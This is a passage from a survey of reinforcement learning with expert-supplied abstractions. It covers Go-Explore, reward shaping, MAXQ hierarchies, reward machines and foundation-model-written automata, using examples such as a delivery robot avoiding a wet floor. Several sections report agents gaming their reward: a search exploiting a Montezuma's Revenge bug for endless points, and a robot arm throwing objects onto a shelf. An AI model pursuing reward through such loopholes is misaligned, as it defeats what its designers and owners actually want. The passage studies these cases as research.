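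The expert writes only this state mapping, and the agent has to discover which abstract states connect. The agent has two learners, and the upper one keeps an initially empty table of abstract states and actions. Each new abstract state gets an "explore" action, which the agent can use up to 100 times to wander without a goal. If the agent wanders into a neighbouring abstract state, an action for making that transition on purpose is added to the table. The upper learner then plans with R-Max, an algorithm that treats an action as highly rewarding until the agent has tried it a set number of times, here also 100. Its plans therefore lead through familiar abstract states towards unfamiliar actions.

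The lower learner is a deep Q-network that takes the screen as input. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the intended neighbouring abstract state and 0 otherwise, and each attempt ends when the player leaves the current abstract state or after 500 steps. Only the upper learner receives the game's own reward. This division makes most moves between abstract states short enough for random actions to succeed occasionally, while the upper learner uses its table for long-range planning.

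In a toy version of the game with 24 rooms, the agent learned to collect the keys, unlock the doors and reach the goal, while a standard deep Q-learner and an agent with a count bonus never scored. In the real game, with the usual several lives, the agent found six rooms in 50 million frames, while the count-bonus agent that Bellemare and colleagues published in 2016 found 15. The player can reach only six rooms without passing timed traps, such as bridges that vanish and reappear, and random actions never got the agent past one. With a single life, the agent still found six rooms, but neither of the other agents left the first room.

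This reversal occurs because a player who dies keeps the key and restarts close to the doors. An agent with lives to spare can therefore fetch the key and jump to its death instead of walking back, which an agent with one life must do. The count bonus came from a model of the screen that treated the key and the player's position as independent, so the way back looked familiar and the bonus there was small. The expert's abstraction keeps separate counts for standing by the ladder with and without the key, so the way back counts as new. The explanation is convincing, but the experiment behind it is small. Roderick and colleagues trained their agent only once, and for the single-life test they used their own version of the count bonus, with which an agent found only 7 to 10 rooms in the ordinary game.

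### Returning before exploring

Counts identify a promising place to explore from, but the agent still has to get back there. Suppose the place is 100 steps away and the agent takes a random action on 5% of its steps. It will make the trip without a random action in only 0.6% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this problem derailment, and their *Go-Explore* algorithm avoids it by returning to the place first and exploring afterwards.

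Go-Explore keeps an archive of abstract states called "cells". It picks a cell, favoring those it has rarely visited, and restores the game state saved there. It then takes 100 random actions and stores any new cells along with the routes to them. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one. This produces only a set of routes, so a neural network learns a policy from them in a second phase. This phase uses the method of Salimans and Chen, which starts the agent near the end of a successful run and moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves.

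Ecoffet and colleagues compared two definitions of a cell. The first requires no knowledge of the game and shrinks the screen to 11×8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness. Screens that then look identical share a cell. For the second, they wrote small programs that read the room, the level and the player's position from the screen, along with the rooms where the player found the keys they are carrying. In both cases, the final neural network receives only the screen as input.

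The search did much better with hand-written cells. With shrunken screens, it solved the first level in 57% of runs, and those runs needed an average of 640 million frames. With hand-written cells, every run solved at least seven levels, and the first level took an average of 57.6 million frames. The gap was wider in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group. The table gives the mean scores of the final policies from both papers. For comparison, human experts average 34,900 points, and the human record is about 1.2 million.

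| Version of Go-Explore | Cells from shrunken screens | Hand-written cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| 2020, without restoring saved states | – | 97,728 |

Part of this gap comes from the rules for choosing cells. With hand-written cells, the search multiplies a cell's weight by 0.1 for every level it lies behind the most advanced one. It also favours cells where the player holds more keys and cells with unvisited neighbours. A shrunken image has no labels for levels or keys, so these rules are a benefit of the expert's abstraction. The scores do not show how much of the gap comes from the rules and how much from a better grouping of states.

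The game Pitfall gives clearer evidence about the grouping, because the extra rules made little difference there. Many of its 255 rooms look almost the same but require different actions. The 2019 search found about 22 rooms and no reward when it used shrunken screens, but it found all 255 rooms when its cells included the room number.

### When the search finds behaviour nobody wanted

Montezuma's Revenge has a bug that lets the player stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of a level, collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. In the 2019 experiments, 57 runs with shrunken screens solved the first level, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the final policy. The version with hand-written cells spent less time on the bug because its selection rule kept sending the search to the newest level.

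In this case, the expert's abstraction steered an agent towards what its designers wanted instead of what the reward measured. It did so only by changing where the agent searched, and gems from the bug were still worth as many points as before.

In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, the abstraction omitted a distinction that could matter to the arm's owner. The arm received a reward only when it had put an object on a particular shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells that record the position of the gripper, whether it is touching or grasping the object, and whether the object is on the shelf. For shelves with doors, the cells also include the positions of the door and its latch. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. In some routes the arm set the object down gently, and in others it threw the object onto the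 shelf. The cells do not record how hard the object lands, so the archive does not favor the gentle routes. An owner with fragile objects would need to add that information to the cells.

The same experiment shows that good abstract states are not enough by themselves. An agent received a count bonus over the same hand-written cells and trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used. It found only a fraction of the cells and never earned the reward for placing the object, largely because it did not learn to grasp reliably.

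Restoring saved states is possible only in a simulator. For other settings, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to travel to a chosen cell. Distant cells are too hard to learn to reach directly, so the policy's subgoal is the next cell on the best known route. After reaching the chosen cell, the agent can continue with further subgoals, including neighbouring cells not yet in the archive. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent discovered over four times as many cells by choosing subgoals this way as by taking random actions. It scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge, which is far below the best score with restored states but more than twice the score with shrunken screens.

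### Exploring without an expert's abstraction

Researchers still use hand-written cells. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the level, room, keys and position from the game's memory, much as Go-Explore does. But several other papers from 2026 explore the same game without hand-written cells.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces Go-Explore's archive with a population of copies of the game. Each copy takes random actions for a few steps. Copies that lose a life restart from the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties going to the one with the most unfamiliar screen. A neural network then learns from the best routes, as in Go-Explore. The final policies averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge, over four times Go-Explore's score with shrunken screens but about a ninth of its best score with hand-written cells. In Pitfall they averaged 101,972,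 slightly below the 102,571 that Go-Explore reached with hand-written cells.

An expert's abstraction is therefore no longer necessary for finding the rewards in these games, at least in a simulator that can restore saved states. People still had to correct the search. When it found a new bug in Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan added a rule that treats exploiting the bug as a death.

In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) object that hand-written cells avoid the hard part of the problem, which is deciding which features matter, and they have the agent learn its own abstraction instead. The agent estimates how novel each screen is and looks for moments when novelty rises well above its average. A segmentation model divides the novel screen into objects, and a second method estimates how much each object contributed to the rise. The algorithm then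 builds a test that checks only the parts of the screen that contributed most. Passing the test becomes a subgoal, and the agent learns a skill for reaching it.

One of the learned tests passes whenever the player is in a certain part of the screen, regardless of the room, the score or the enemies. Another requires the player to be near the skulls with a sword. In Montezuma's Revenge, the number of skills levelled off at about 200. Over five training runs, the agent had the best final performance on all three test tasks, ahead of two agents without skills and one whose subgoals were whole screens.

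The comparison with whole screens could be unfair, because an agent that rarely reaches its subgoals also explores less and finds worse ones. Bagaria and colleagues therefore gave both agents the same fixed set of novel screens from Montezuma's Revenge. The agent with abstract subgoals finished with about 1,100 points, while the agent that had to match the whole screen scored 0. This is good evidence that ignoring irrelevant features makes subgoals easier to reach. The score is still far below the 97,728 points of the Go-Explore version that also travels without restoring states, although the two agents differ in many other ways. Some of the learned subgoals were useless, such as those that depended on a moving enemy.

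Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, build skills from features that change slowly as the agent moves. Each feature yields one skill that increases it and one that decreases it. Combining skills from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge takes the player to the key in a handful of decisions, compared with about 70 using single actions. Two skills that Lintunen and Machado examined also worked in rooms the agent had not yet seen. The agent, Wayfarer, outperformed the three agents it was compared with on this game. Across ten difficult Atari games, learning skills multiplied the median score by 2.5 after 100 million frames.

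Lintunen and Machado argue that giving an agent its subgoals assumes what the agent should discover, and that the method is then only as general as those subgoals. This objection is strong if the abstraction is only meant to help the agent find reward, but weaker if the expert also wants to express a preference. Novelty and slow change are properties of the agent's experience, and an agent could use them to learn an excellent map of a building without any sign that the owner wants the floor kept clean.

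### Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping

Jewett and Saisubramanian ask the expert for a state mapping and an abstract model with transitions and rewards, so a planner can find a route before the agent starts exploring. They argue that precise dynamics are often hard to specify, but that experts can describe a task's high-level structure and its users' preferences. Their method, Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping, uses this description to choose subgoals and shape the reward.

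1. **Map the state.** The state mapping φ converts the agent's continuous state s into an abstract state z = φ(s).
2. **Solve the abstract model.** A planner computes the optimal value V*(z) of the abstract states for the current task, using the expert's transitions T and rewards R_H.
3. **Choose the subgoal.** The planner finds the best abstract action a* in z. The state it leads to, g = T(z, a*), becomes the subgoal.
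4. **Act.** The policy π(a | s, g) receives the full ground state and the subgoal, and selects a movement.
5. **Shape the reward.** The agent receives the sparse reward plus γV*(φ(s′)) − V*(φ(s)).
6. **Update the policy.** A single policy learns from the experience with every subgoal.

The agent then repeats the process from its new state, even if the plan did not include that state.

For example, suppose the abstract model of DoorKey has four actions, each with a reward of −1: pick up the key, open the door, go through it and walk to the goal. The starting state then has a value of −4, holding the key has a value of −3, and the goal has a value of 0. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03. A step that stays in the starting abstract state earns 0.99 × (−4) + 4 = 0.04, and dropping the key earns 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. The agent gets a clear signal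 at each stage, and the subgoal indicates which stage comes next.

In Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping, the expert writes down the connections between abstract states, so the agent can aim for the key from its first episode, but a mistake in the model sends the agent to the wrong place. The agent in Roderick and colleagues' Deep Abstract Q-Networks discovers these connections by exploring, which takes time but requires less from the expert.

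The shaping theorem covers the bonus because V*(φ(s)) assigns a score to each ground state, although time limits can weaken the theorem's guarantee, as they can with other potentials. The subgoal needs a separate argument because it gives the policy an additional input. Within one task, the planner computes the subgoal g from φ(s), so if it breaks ties consistently, the same ground state always comes with the same subgoal. Any policy that uses s and g therefore behaves exactly like some policy that uses s alone. The subgoal can make a good policy easier to learn and to reuse in other tasks, but it does not change which behaviour is optimal under the sparse reward.

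### What the experiments measured

Jewett and Saisubramanian tested Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping with their grid and room abstractions on randomly generated tasks with continuous movement, including mazes, a version of DoorKey and tasks with coloured objects. It learned from less experience and completed more tasks than existing hierarchical methods, and its performance held up better as the tasks became more complex.

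They also tested trained agents on new tasks without further training. The method should help with new mazes because the planner solves each one from its abstract model, and the policy only has to reach the next subgoal, which is much the same job in a hard maze as in an easy one. An object in an unfamiliar colour may cause more trouble. The planner can treat the colour as another label, but the policy network has to act on an input it never received in training.

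The room abstraction cannot guide the agent if the maze is a single room. Every position then has the same abstract state, so there are no subgoals between the start and the goal. Shaping doesn't help either. If the room has a value of −1 and γ = 0.99, each step inside it earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01, whether the agent moves towards the goal or into a dead end. The agent still has little more than the sparse reward to learn from. The grid abstraction divides the same maze into many cells, so the planner can lead the agent around the walls one cell at a time. People naturally describe a maze in terms of rooms, but this abstraction helps only if the difficulty lies in getting from one room to another.

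A finer abstraction can still cause aliasing, an error in which the state mapping merges ground states that need different actions. Suppose one grid cell contains floor on both sides of a locked door. An agent on the near side needs the key, while an agent on the far side can continue to the goal, but the mapping gives them the same value and subgoal.

Roderick and colleagues describe a similar case in which an impassable wall divides room A. The agent can enter A from room B on one side of the wall and leave for room C on the other. Once the planner has recorded both transitions, it treats A as a passage from B to C, even though the wall blocks the way. They solve this by making the two halves of the room separate abstract states. Similarly, with a locked door, the mapping must include whichever distinction it omitted, such as which side of the door the agent is on or whether the door is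 locked. Longer training would not fix the error, because the planner uses only the abstract state.

The experiments measure how often the agent succeeds and how much experience it needs, but not whether it follows a user's preference, even though the paper gives preferences as a reason for using expert abstractions. A test would need a task with at least two ways to succeed and an expert who prefers one that the sparse reward ranks lower. The delivery robot is such a case. With abstract costs of 15 for the wet floor and 12 for the corridor, the planner's subgoals lead along the corridor, but the shaped reward still has its optimum on the wet floor. The theory does not predict which route the agent would take after a realistic amount of training.

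Researchers could train the robot with these costs and count how often it uses each route, then swap the costs and train it again. The swap would help show whether the robot is responding to the costs or choosing the corridor for an unrelated reason, such as easier steering. Success rates cannot replace this test, since a robot that crossed the wet floor on every delivery would still score 100%.

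## Abstraction as part of the task

If the delivery robot's owner wants clean floors, a delivery that leaves tracks is not a full success, and giving it a reward of 1 specifies the wrong task. Advice, whether given through potential-based shaping or subgoals, cannot correct this because it does not change which behaviour is optimal. To constrain the agent, a preference must change either what the agent is allowed to do or the reward it receives. When it does, the expert's abstraction helps to define the task.

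*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) describes two roles that a reward can play. It can define the task, or it can supply the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. An expert who only gives advice needs the bread crumbs, but an expert with a preference has to define the task, which makes the expert's mistakes binding too. An agent can overcome a bad potential with enough training. But if the expert requires the corridor and the caretaker locks it at weekends, the robot delivers nothing at weekends, however long it trains.

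### Restricting the agent's policies

A programmer can constrain an agent by writing part of its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) have the programmer supply a set of finite-state machines that can call one another. Each machine fixes some decisions and leaves others open, and the agent learns only the open ones. They aimed to reduce the search by using prior knowledge, and demonstrated this on a problem with several thousand states.

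For the delivery robot, the top machine might call "go to the corridor", "follow the corridor" and "enter the office" in that order, while the agent decides how to steer. No choice in the machine leads across the wet floor, so the corridor route is the best policy left, and the agent learns it even though the sparse reward alone favours crossing the wet floor.

An agent restricted in this way has to use the expert's skills even when they fail. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent from learning the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Letting the agent use its basic actions as well as the expert's skills would fix this, and Sutton, Precup and Singh proved in 1998 that learning then converges to the optimal policy of the original task. But this also reduces the expert's structure to advice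 again, so the wet floor becomes available and the sparse reward still favours it.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) introduced MAXQ, a looser form of restriction. The programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends and which actions or smaller subtasks it may use. In the paper's main example, a taxi must get a passenger and then deliver them. Both subtasks use a third, "navigate", in which the taxi may move in four directions but may not pick up or drop off the passenger.

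MAXQ also splits the value of a choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V(a, s) is the expected reward while the agent carries out subtask a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for completing the larger task i afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one square from its passenger, each action gives a reward of −1 and a delivery gives 20. Getting the passenger takes one move and one pick-up, so V is −2. Delivering takes seven moves and one put-down, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and the total is 10. Because the agent learns the parts separately, it can use what it learns about navigation to both get and deliver passengers.

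### What "optimal" means inside a hierarchy

Once an expert has restricted the policies, the optimal policy may no longer be among them. Dietterich distinguishes two weaker goals:

- A **hierarchically optimal** policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A **recursively optimal** policy solves each subtask as well as possible, given how the agent performs the smaller subtasks inside it, but without regard to what comes afterwards.

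His example is a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and walk to a goal in the next room, with a penalty of 1 per move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The robot starts on a square four moves from the upper door and two from the lower. Because the subtask "leave the room" ends at either door, a recursively optimal robot takes the nearer, lower door, for a total penalty of 2 + 6 = 8, while a hierarchically optimal robot takes the upper door, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6.

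The programmer can close this gap with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that depends on how a subtask ends and that the agent uses only while learning. With pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, the robot takes the upper door. But the programmer has to guess these values in advance. Parr and Russell's method does not need such guesses, because its learning algorithm converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, as Parr proved.

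Recursive optimality is a weaker guarantee than hierarchical optimality, but it can be more useful to an expert with a preference. Suppose the subtask "leave the lobby" can end at the corridor or at the wet floor, and the expert assigns a pseudo-reward of 0 to the corridor and −100 to the wet floor. Dietterich used values like these to mark good and bad endings. A recursively optimal robot leaves by the corridor. A hierarchically optimal robot maximises the environment's reward over everything the hierarchy allows, so it crosses the wet floor. To stop it, the expert would have to remove that exit from the hierarchy.

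Errors in the abstraction also persist. Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes when defining when a subtask ends. Suppose the robot can also walk back into the first room, and the programmer counts the second room's subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back out, enters again and repeats this forever. More training does not help because the robot is already solving each subtask as written.

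Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a further loss that occurs even when the hierarchy itself stays the same. An agent normally finishes one subtask before it chooses the next. If chance moves it somewhere unexpected, another subtask may have become the better choice, but the agent is committed. The loss has one part that comes from how the trained agent acts and another from what it was trained to do. In a small grid world with a cost of 1 per step, the expected returns are:

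| Training assumes that the agent | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| finishes each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| chooses again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Normal practice gives −12. Letting the same agent choose again at every step raises this to −11, and also training it to act this way raises it to −8. An agent trained to choose at every step but forced to finish its subtasks does worst.

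Liu and Jing also measured these effects with agents that learned their own subtasks. In a four-room grid where a third of the moves could slip, an agent with eight subtasks took 28.9 steps on average. It took 23.4 steps when it could choose its subtask again at every step, and 16.8 after it was trained to do so. In one simulated walking task, choosing at every step raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%, but the relative gains in three other control tasks were below 5%. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse, which supports the usual argument that committing to a subtask helps exploration.

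These losses are measured in the environment's reward, which may not reflect what the owner wants. If an expert made "mop the room" a single subtask because the owner wants each room finished before the robot leaves it, a robot that reconsiders at every step may earn more reward by leaving halfway. That would not be an improvement for the owner, because the commitment to finishing the room is what the owner wanted.

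### Preferences that need memory

An expert can instead leave every action available and change the reward. For the wet floor, a small penalty on each wet square is enough. This penalty is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Some preferences about the order of events cannot be expressed with any Markov reward.

A robot starts in the middle of three squares in a row, with a coffee machine on the left and an office on the right. Its owner wants it to visit the coffee machine and then the office, where the episode ends. The ground state records only the robot's square, so when the robot returns to the middle with the coffee, it is in the same state as at the start. No reward on these squares can therefore make the owner's order the only best behaviour. If going left from the middle earns more, the robot keeps going left and never reaches the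 office. If going right earns more, it never gets the coffee. If the two are equal, going straight to the office is as good as getting the coffee first.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if each state has its own list of best actions and the set includes every policy that chooses from these lists. The task "always go in the same direction" does not meet this condition. "Always north" and "always east" are both acceptable, so north and east are on the list in every state. A policy that zigzags between them would then also be optimal, even though the task forbids it.

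Abel and colleagues proved that such failures occur for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of individual runs. For some tasks, no reward works even if the designer can also choose the discount factor. Their algorithm uses linear programming to find a suitable reward for a given finite environment or show that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found tasks that no reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An expert who wants one reward for several buildings may find that a suitable reward exists for each building but that no single reward suits them all.

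All of this depends on what the ground state includes. If it included "has coffee", the middle square would be two states, and an ordinary reward would be enough. A reward machine adds this kind of memory without changing the environment.

### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set P of named facts, such as "at the coffee machine". It has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩:

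- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- δ_u(u, σ) gives the next machine state, where σ is the set of facts that are now true.
- δ_r(u, σ) gives the reward.

A labelling function L connects the machine to the ground environment. When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, L returns the facts σ = L(s, a, s′). The machine then moves from state u to u′ = δ_u(u, σ) and outputs the reward r = δ_r(u, σ).

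Their running example is an office where the agent must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine has two states besides the end:

| Machine state | Facts after the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | On a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | At the coffee machine | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | On a decoration | End | 0 |
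| u₁ | At the office, not on a decoration | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent enters the office first. The reward machine is in u₀, so it stays there and gives no reward. The agent then reaches the coffee machine, which moves the reward machine to u₁, again with no reward. When the agent returns to the office, the reward machine gives a reward of 1 and the task ends. The agent may have entered the office from the same square with the same action both times, but the reward machine was in a different state.

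The agent needs the machine state as well as the ground state, so its policy takes the pair (s, u) as input. With these pairs as states, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. In the three-square example, the best action is left in (middle, u₀) and right in (middle, u₁), behaviour that no reward on squares alone could single out.

The rule about decorations is a preference in the sense used here, because an agent could deliver the coffee just as successfully by walking over them. The rule is absolute in this machine, but an expert can also write a preference that allows trade-offs. Suppose a machine gives the delivery robot a reward of 1 for arriving dry and w for arriving after it has crossed the wet floor. With γ = 0.99, the robot prefers the 12-step corridor to the 10-step crossing for any w below 0.98. It accepts a dry route of up to 15 steps if w = 0.95, and up to 78 if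 w = 0.5. If a trolley blocks every dry route, the robot still makes the delivery. The owner can therefore use w to express how much keeping off the wet floor matters, but few owners could say whether the limit should be 15 steps or 78.

A machine can remember only those differences between histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It can require three visits to a room, using one state for each, but it cannot count visits without an upper limit, so it cannot express a task such as "visit the two rooms equally often".

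### Learning with reward machines

The 2018 paper that introduced reward machines also introduced a learning method that keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state. Because the agent has access to the machine, it can learn from rewards it did not receive. If it enters the office without coffee, it can work out that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in state u₁ and update the table for u₁ too. Toro Icarte and colleagues reported that this and related methods learned from less experience and found better policies in both grid worlds and continuous environments.

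The labelling function remained a burden because someone had to program a test for every fact. Two newer approaches reduce this work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) removed the function and put conditions on the raw state, such as "x is between 4 and 5", into the machine. They proved that Q-learning with these machines converges under the usual assumptions. In their experiments, the method matched existing reward machine methods and outperformed learning without a machine. The expert still has to describe the wet floor, but does so with a range of coordinates.

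In Krug and Neider's method, the agent can also infer the machine itself. The agent starts with a one-state machine and looks for runs in which the environment's reward differs from the machine's prediction. After each such run, it builds a new machine that fits all the discrepancies so far. This can reveal the structure of an existing reward but not a preference for dry floors, because an environment that gives the same reward for both routes never produces a discrepancy.

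In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), Li, Klassen and colleagues train the labelling function on examples. For a simulated robot arm, they used 350 runs labelled with facts such as whether the arm is holding the red block. A person can then combine these facts into new reward machines, and the agent computes its own rewards from the learned labels. The agent learned complex behaviours that never appeared in the labelled runs, while methods that did not build tasks out of separate facts failed. Errors in the learned labels can still cause the agent to be rewarded for the wrong run.

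Li and colleagues also note that the machine rarely changes state while an arm moves at random, because a fact such as "the block is in the air" hardly ever becomes true. To address this, they add potential-based shaping, computed from learned estimates of how close the arm is to making each fact true. The machine defines the task and the shaping helps the agent learn it, so the agent needs both roles that Abel and colleagues distinguish.

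### Ranking runs with an automaton

Choosing the numbers in a reward machine can be as hard as choosing w for the wet floor. *RLAF* (Reinforcement Learning from Automaton Feedback; Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton to rank runs instead. The method has three steps.

1. **Score the runs.** Each run τ gets score(τ) = w_s·N_s(τ) − w_d·d(τ). N_s is the number of subgoals that the agent completed in the right order, and d is the distance from where the run ended to the next subgoal, or to the final goal if no subgoals remain. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d.
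2. **Learn a reward.** The higher score wins each comparison between two runs. A model learns a reward r̂ for each combination of ground state, automaton state and action, so that the preferred run has the higher total.
3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary algorithm maximises r̂. In the "static" version, the reward is then fixed. In the "dynamic" version, the new policy produces more runs to rank, and the cycle repeats.

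For example, let w_s = 10 and w_d = 1. A run that completes two subgoals and ends six squares from the third scores 14. A run that completes one and ends right next to the second scores 9, so the first run wins. The training loss for a preferred run τ_p and a rejected run τ_n is

max(0, m − [R̂(τ_p) − R̂(τ_n)]),

where R̂ is the discounted total of the learned rewards and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the totals differ by m. It asks for the same margin whether the runs differ by a whole subgoal or a single square, so the learned reward has no reliable information about how much better one run is.

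The rankings enforce the required order of subgoals, but they don't reflect preferences a person might have among successful runs. Every run that completes all the subgoals in order and reaches the goal has the same N_s and a distance of 0, so all such runs tie. An owner who prefers the corridor would have to make it a subgoal. Alinejad and colleagues propose a second score that can separate successful runs by adding up values for the automaton's transitions. These values come from an agent trained on a simpler version of the task, so they depend on the reward used to train that agent.

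The paper proves that the final policy is close to optimal for a true objective R*, under four assumptions:

- Whenever the automaton prefers one run to another, R* is higher for that run by at least a fixed amount.
- The reward model is flexible enough to reproduce the ranking.
- After training, the learned total is within a small error ε_r of R* for most runs, with high probability.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state.

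The policy's value is then at most ε_r + ε_t below the best possible, where ε_t covers the remaining unusual runs. This bound depends mostly on the third assumption, which rankings alone cannot justify. An objective with every total doubled gives the same rankings as R*, so no number of comparisons can show which of the two the learned totals are close to. The first assumption requires the automaton to agree with the true objective, which is what an owner would want to check.

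Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds, a cart that collects items on hilly terrain and a simulated warehouse robot. They compared it with a hand-written reward, two other ways of turning the automaton into rewards and a reward machine, mainly by the reward earned per step of training. The dynamic version did best in two of the grid worlds. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often ahead. Both beat every alternative on the cart and warehouse tasks. This is good evidence that learning a reward from rankings can be efficient, although the reward machine used only one set of reward values, +1 for progress and −0.1 per step, and might have done better with others.

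They also checked the transition-based score on 200 partial runs in one grid world. The agent went on to finish the task 94% of the time from the end points of runs with above-median scores, compared with 73% for the rest. A high score is therefore a sign of progress. None of these experiments tested whether a person would agree with the rankings.

The abstract calls the method "human-independent", which is accurate for the training loop, where no person compares runs. But the experiments take the automaton as given, and the paper acknowledges that writing one requires domain knowledge and can be difficult in large environments. Someone must also choose the facts, the order of the subgoals and the measure of distance. Writing an automaton instead of judging runs saves a lot of labour, but the automaton can rank runs only by what its author included. A person who watches two deliveries may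 object to tracks on the floor even if they had never thought to list them.

### When a foundation model writes the machine

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, to write a reward machine from a description of the task and an image of the environment. The model also writes Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state. Over several rounds, a second model critiques the draft and the first revises it. A person can replace the second model in any round. During training, the agent receives the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's reward, along with a numerical encoding of the current instruction. Instructions such as "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so the agent can apply what it learned in one task to another.

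With machines written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the agents learned tasks that they could not learn from the sparse reward alone. In DoorKey, they outperformed agents without a machine on every grid size. In three harder grid tasks with several doors or obstacles, they came close to the maximum reward, while none of the alternatives made progress. In a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, an agent learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, although the environment rewarded only the diamond. Success rates also rose on most of the robot-arm tasks. Each result is an average over three training runs.

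People corrected some of the machines:

| Environment | Human contribution |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | None, apart from a check that the machine was correct after three rounds |
| UnlockPickup | Pointed out that the agent might drop the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | None |
| KeyCorridor | Asked for more intermediate rewards, such as for entering new rooms |
| Minecraft-like world | None |
| Robot-arm tasks | Rescaled the rewards, because the arm grasped objects without moving them |
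| 1,000 generated grid tasks | None; another language model judged the machines |

These corrections concern how the environment works and how to make learning easier. None of them expresses a preference between two ways of succeeding, which the tasks didn't require.

According to the paper, such a preference could not enter through the machine anyway. Its Proposition 1 states that the machine preserves the optimal policies of the sparse task if no cycle of machine states has a positive total reward and the reward for the goal is larger than everything the agent could collect without reaching it. The machine would then serve only as advice. But these conditions are too weak when later rewards count for less. Suppose a machine gives the delivery robot a reward of 1 for arriving and the earlier one-off bonus of 0.05 for passing the reception desk. It meets both conditions, but the bonus still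 makes the longer route past the desk optimal. The conditions discourage the agent from collecting bonuses instead of finishing, but they do not determine how it reaches the goal.

This matters little in DoorKey, where every successful run must pick up the key and open the door, but it matters more when a subgoal is optional. The model then determines which detours earn a bonus, based on what it learned about similar tasks rather than anything the owner asked for. The machine can therefore include the model's assumptions about how people usually do the task, as well as the goal in the prompt and any corrections from a person who checks it.

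Better models should need fewer corrections. Among the open models that Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared on the 1,000 grid tasks, larger ones wrote correct automata more reliably. But even a better model can't know about the tracks on this owner's floor unless someone mentions them. The owner could add a sentence about them to the prompt and then read the resulting automaton. A short automaton is fairly easy to check, because if the labelling code has no test for a wet floor, no reward can depend on whether the floor is wet.

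## Abstraction as an incomplete account of what the expert knows and wants

An owner who reads an automaton can add whatever they notice is missing, but people rarely notice an omission if they cannot imagine things going differently. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea. The user never thinks to say that tea needs water. They also don't say that they expect good tea leaves, so the robot uses the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard because they are closest. Asking "Is that everything?" would not help, because the user would sincerely answer yes. They could easily answer a specific question, such as whether they would mind tea made without water.

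Suppose the user also explains how to make the tea, starting with climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but the robot cannot climb ladders. If the explanation is part of the task, the robot can never complete the task. If the explanation is only advice, the robot will learn to make tea without the ladder but will have no reason to use the good leaves. The robot should skip the ladder but still use the good leaves. To do that, it must treat the explanation as evidence of what the user believes and wants.

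The strongest case for the third view of abstractions is that experts forget things, simplify and hold false beliefs, so one model can contain facts, mistakes and wishes. An agent that obeys the whole model keeps its mistakes, and an agent that uses it only as a starting point can lose the expert's wishes. The agent should instead work out which parts of the model it can rely on.

### A household robot and three mistakes

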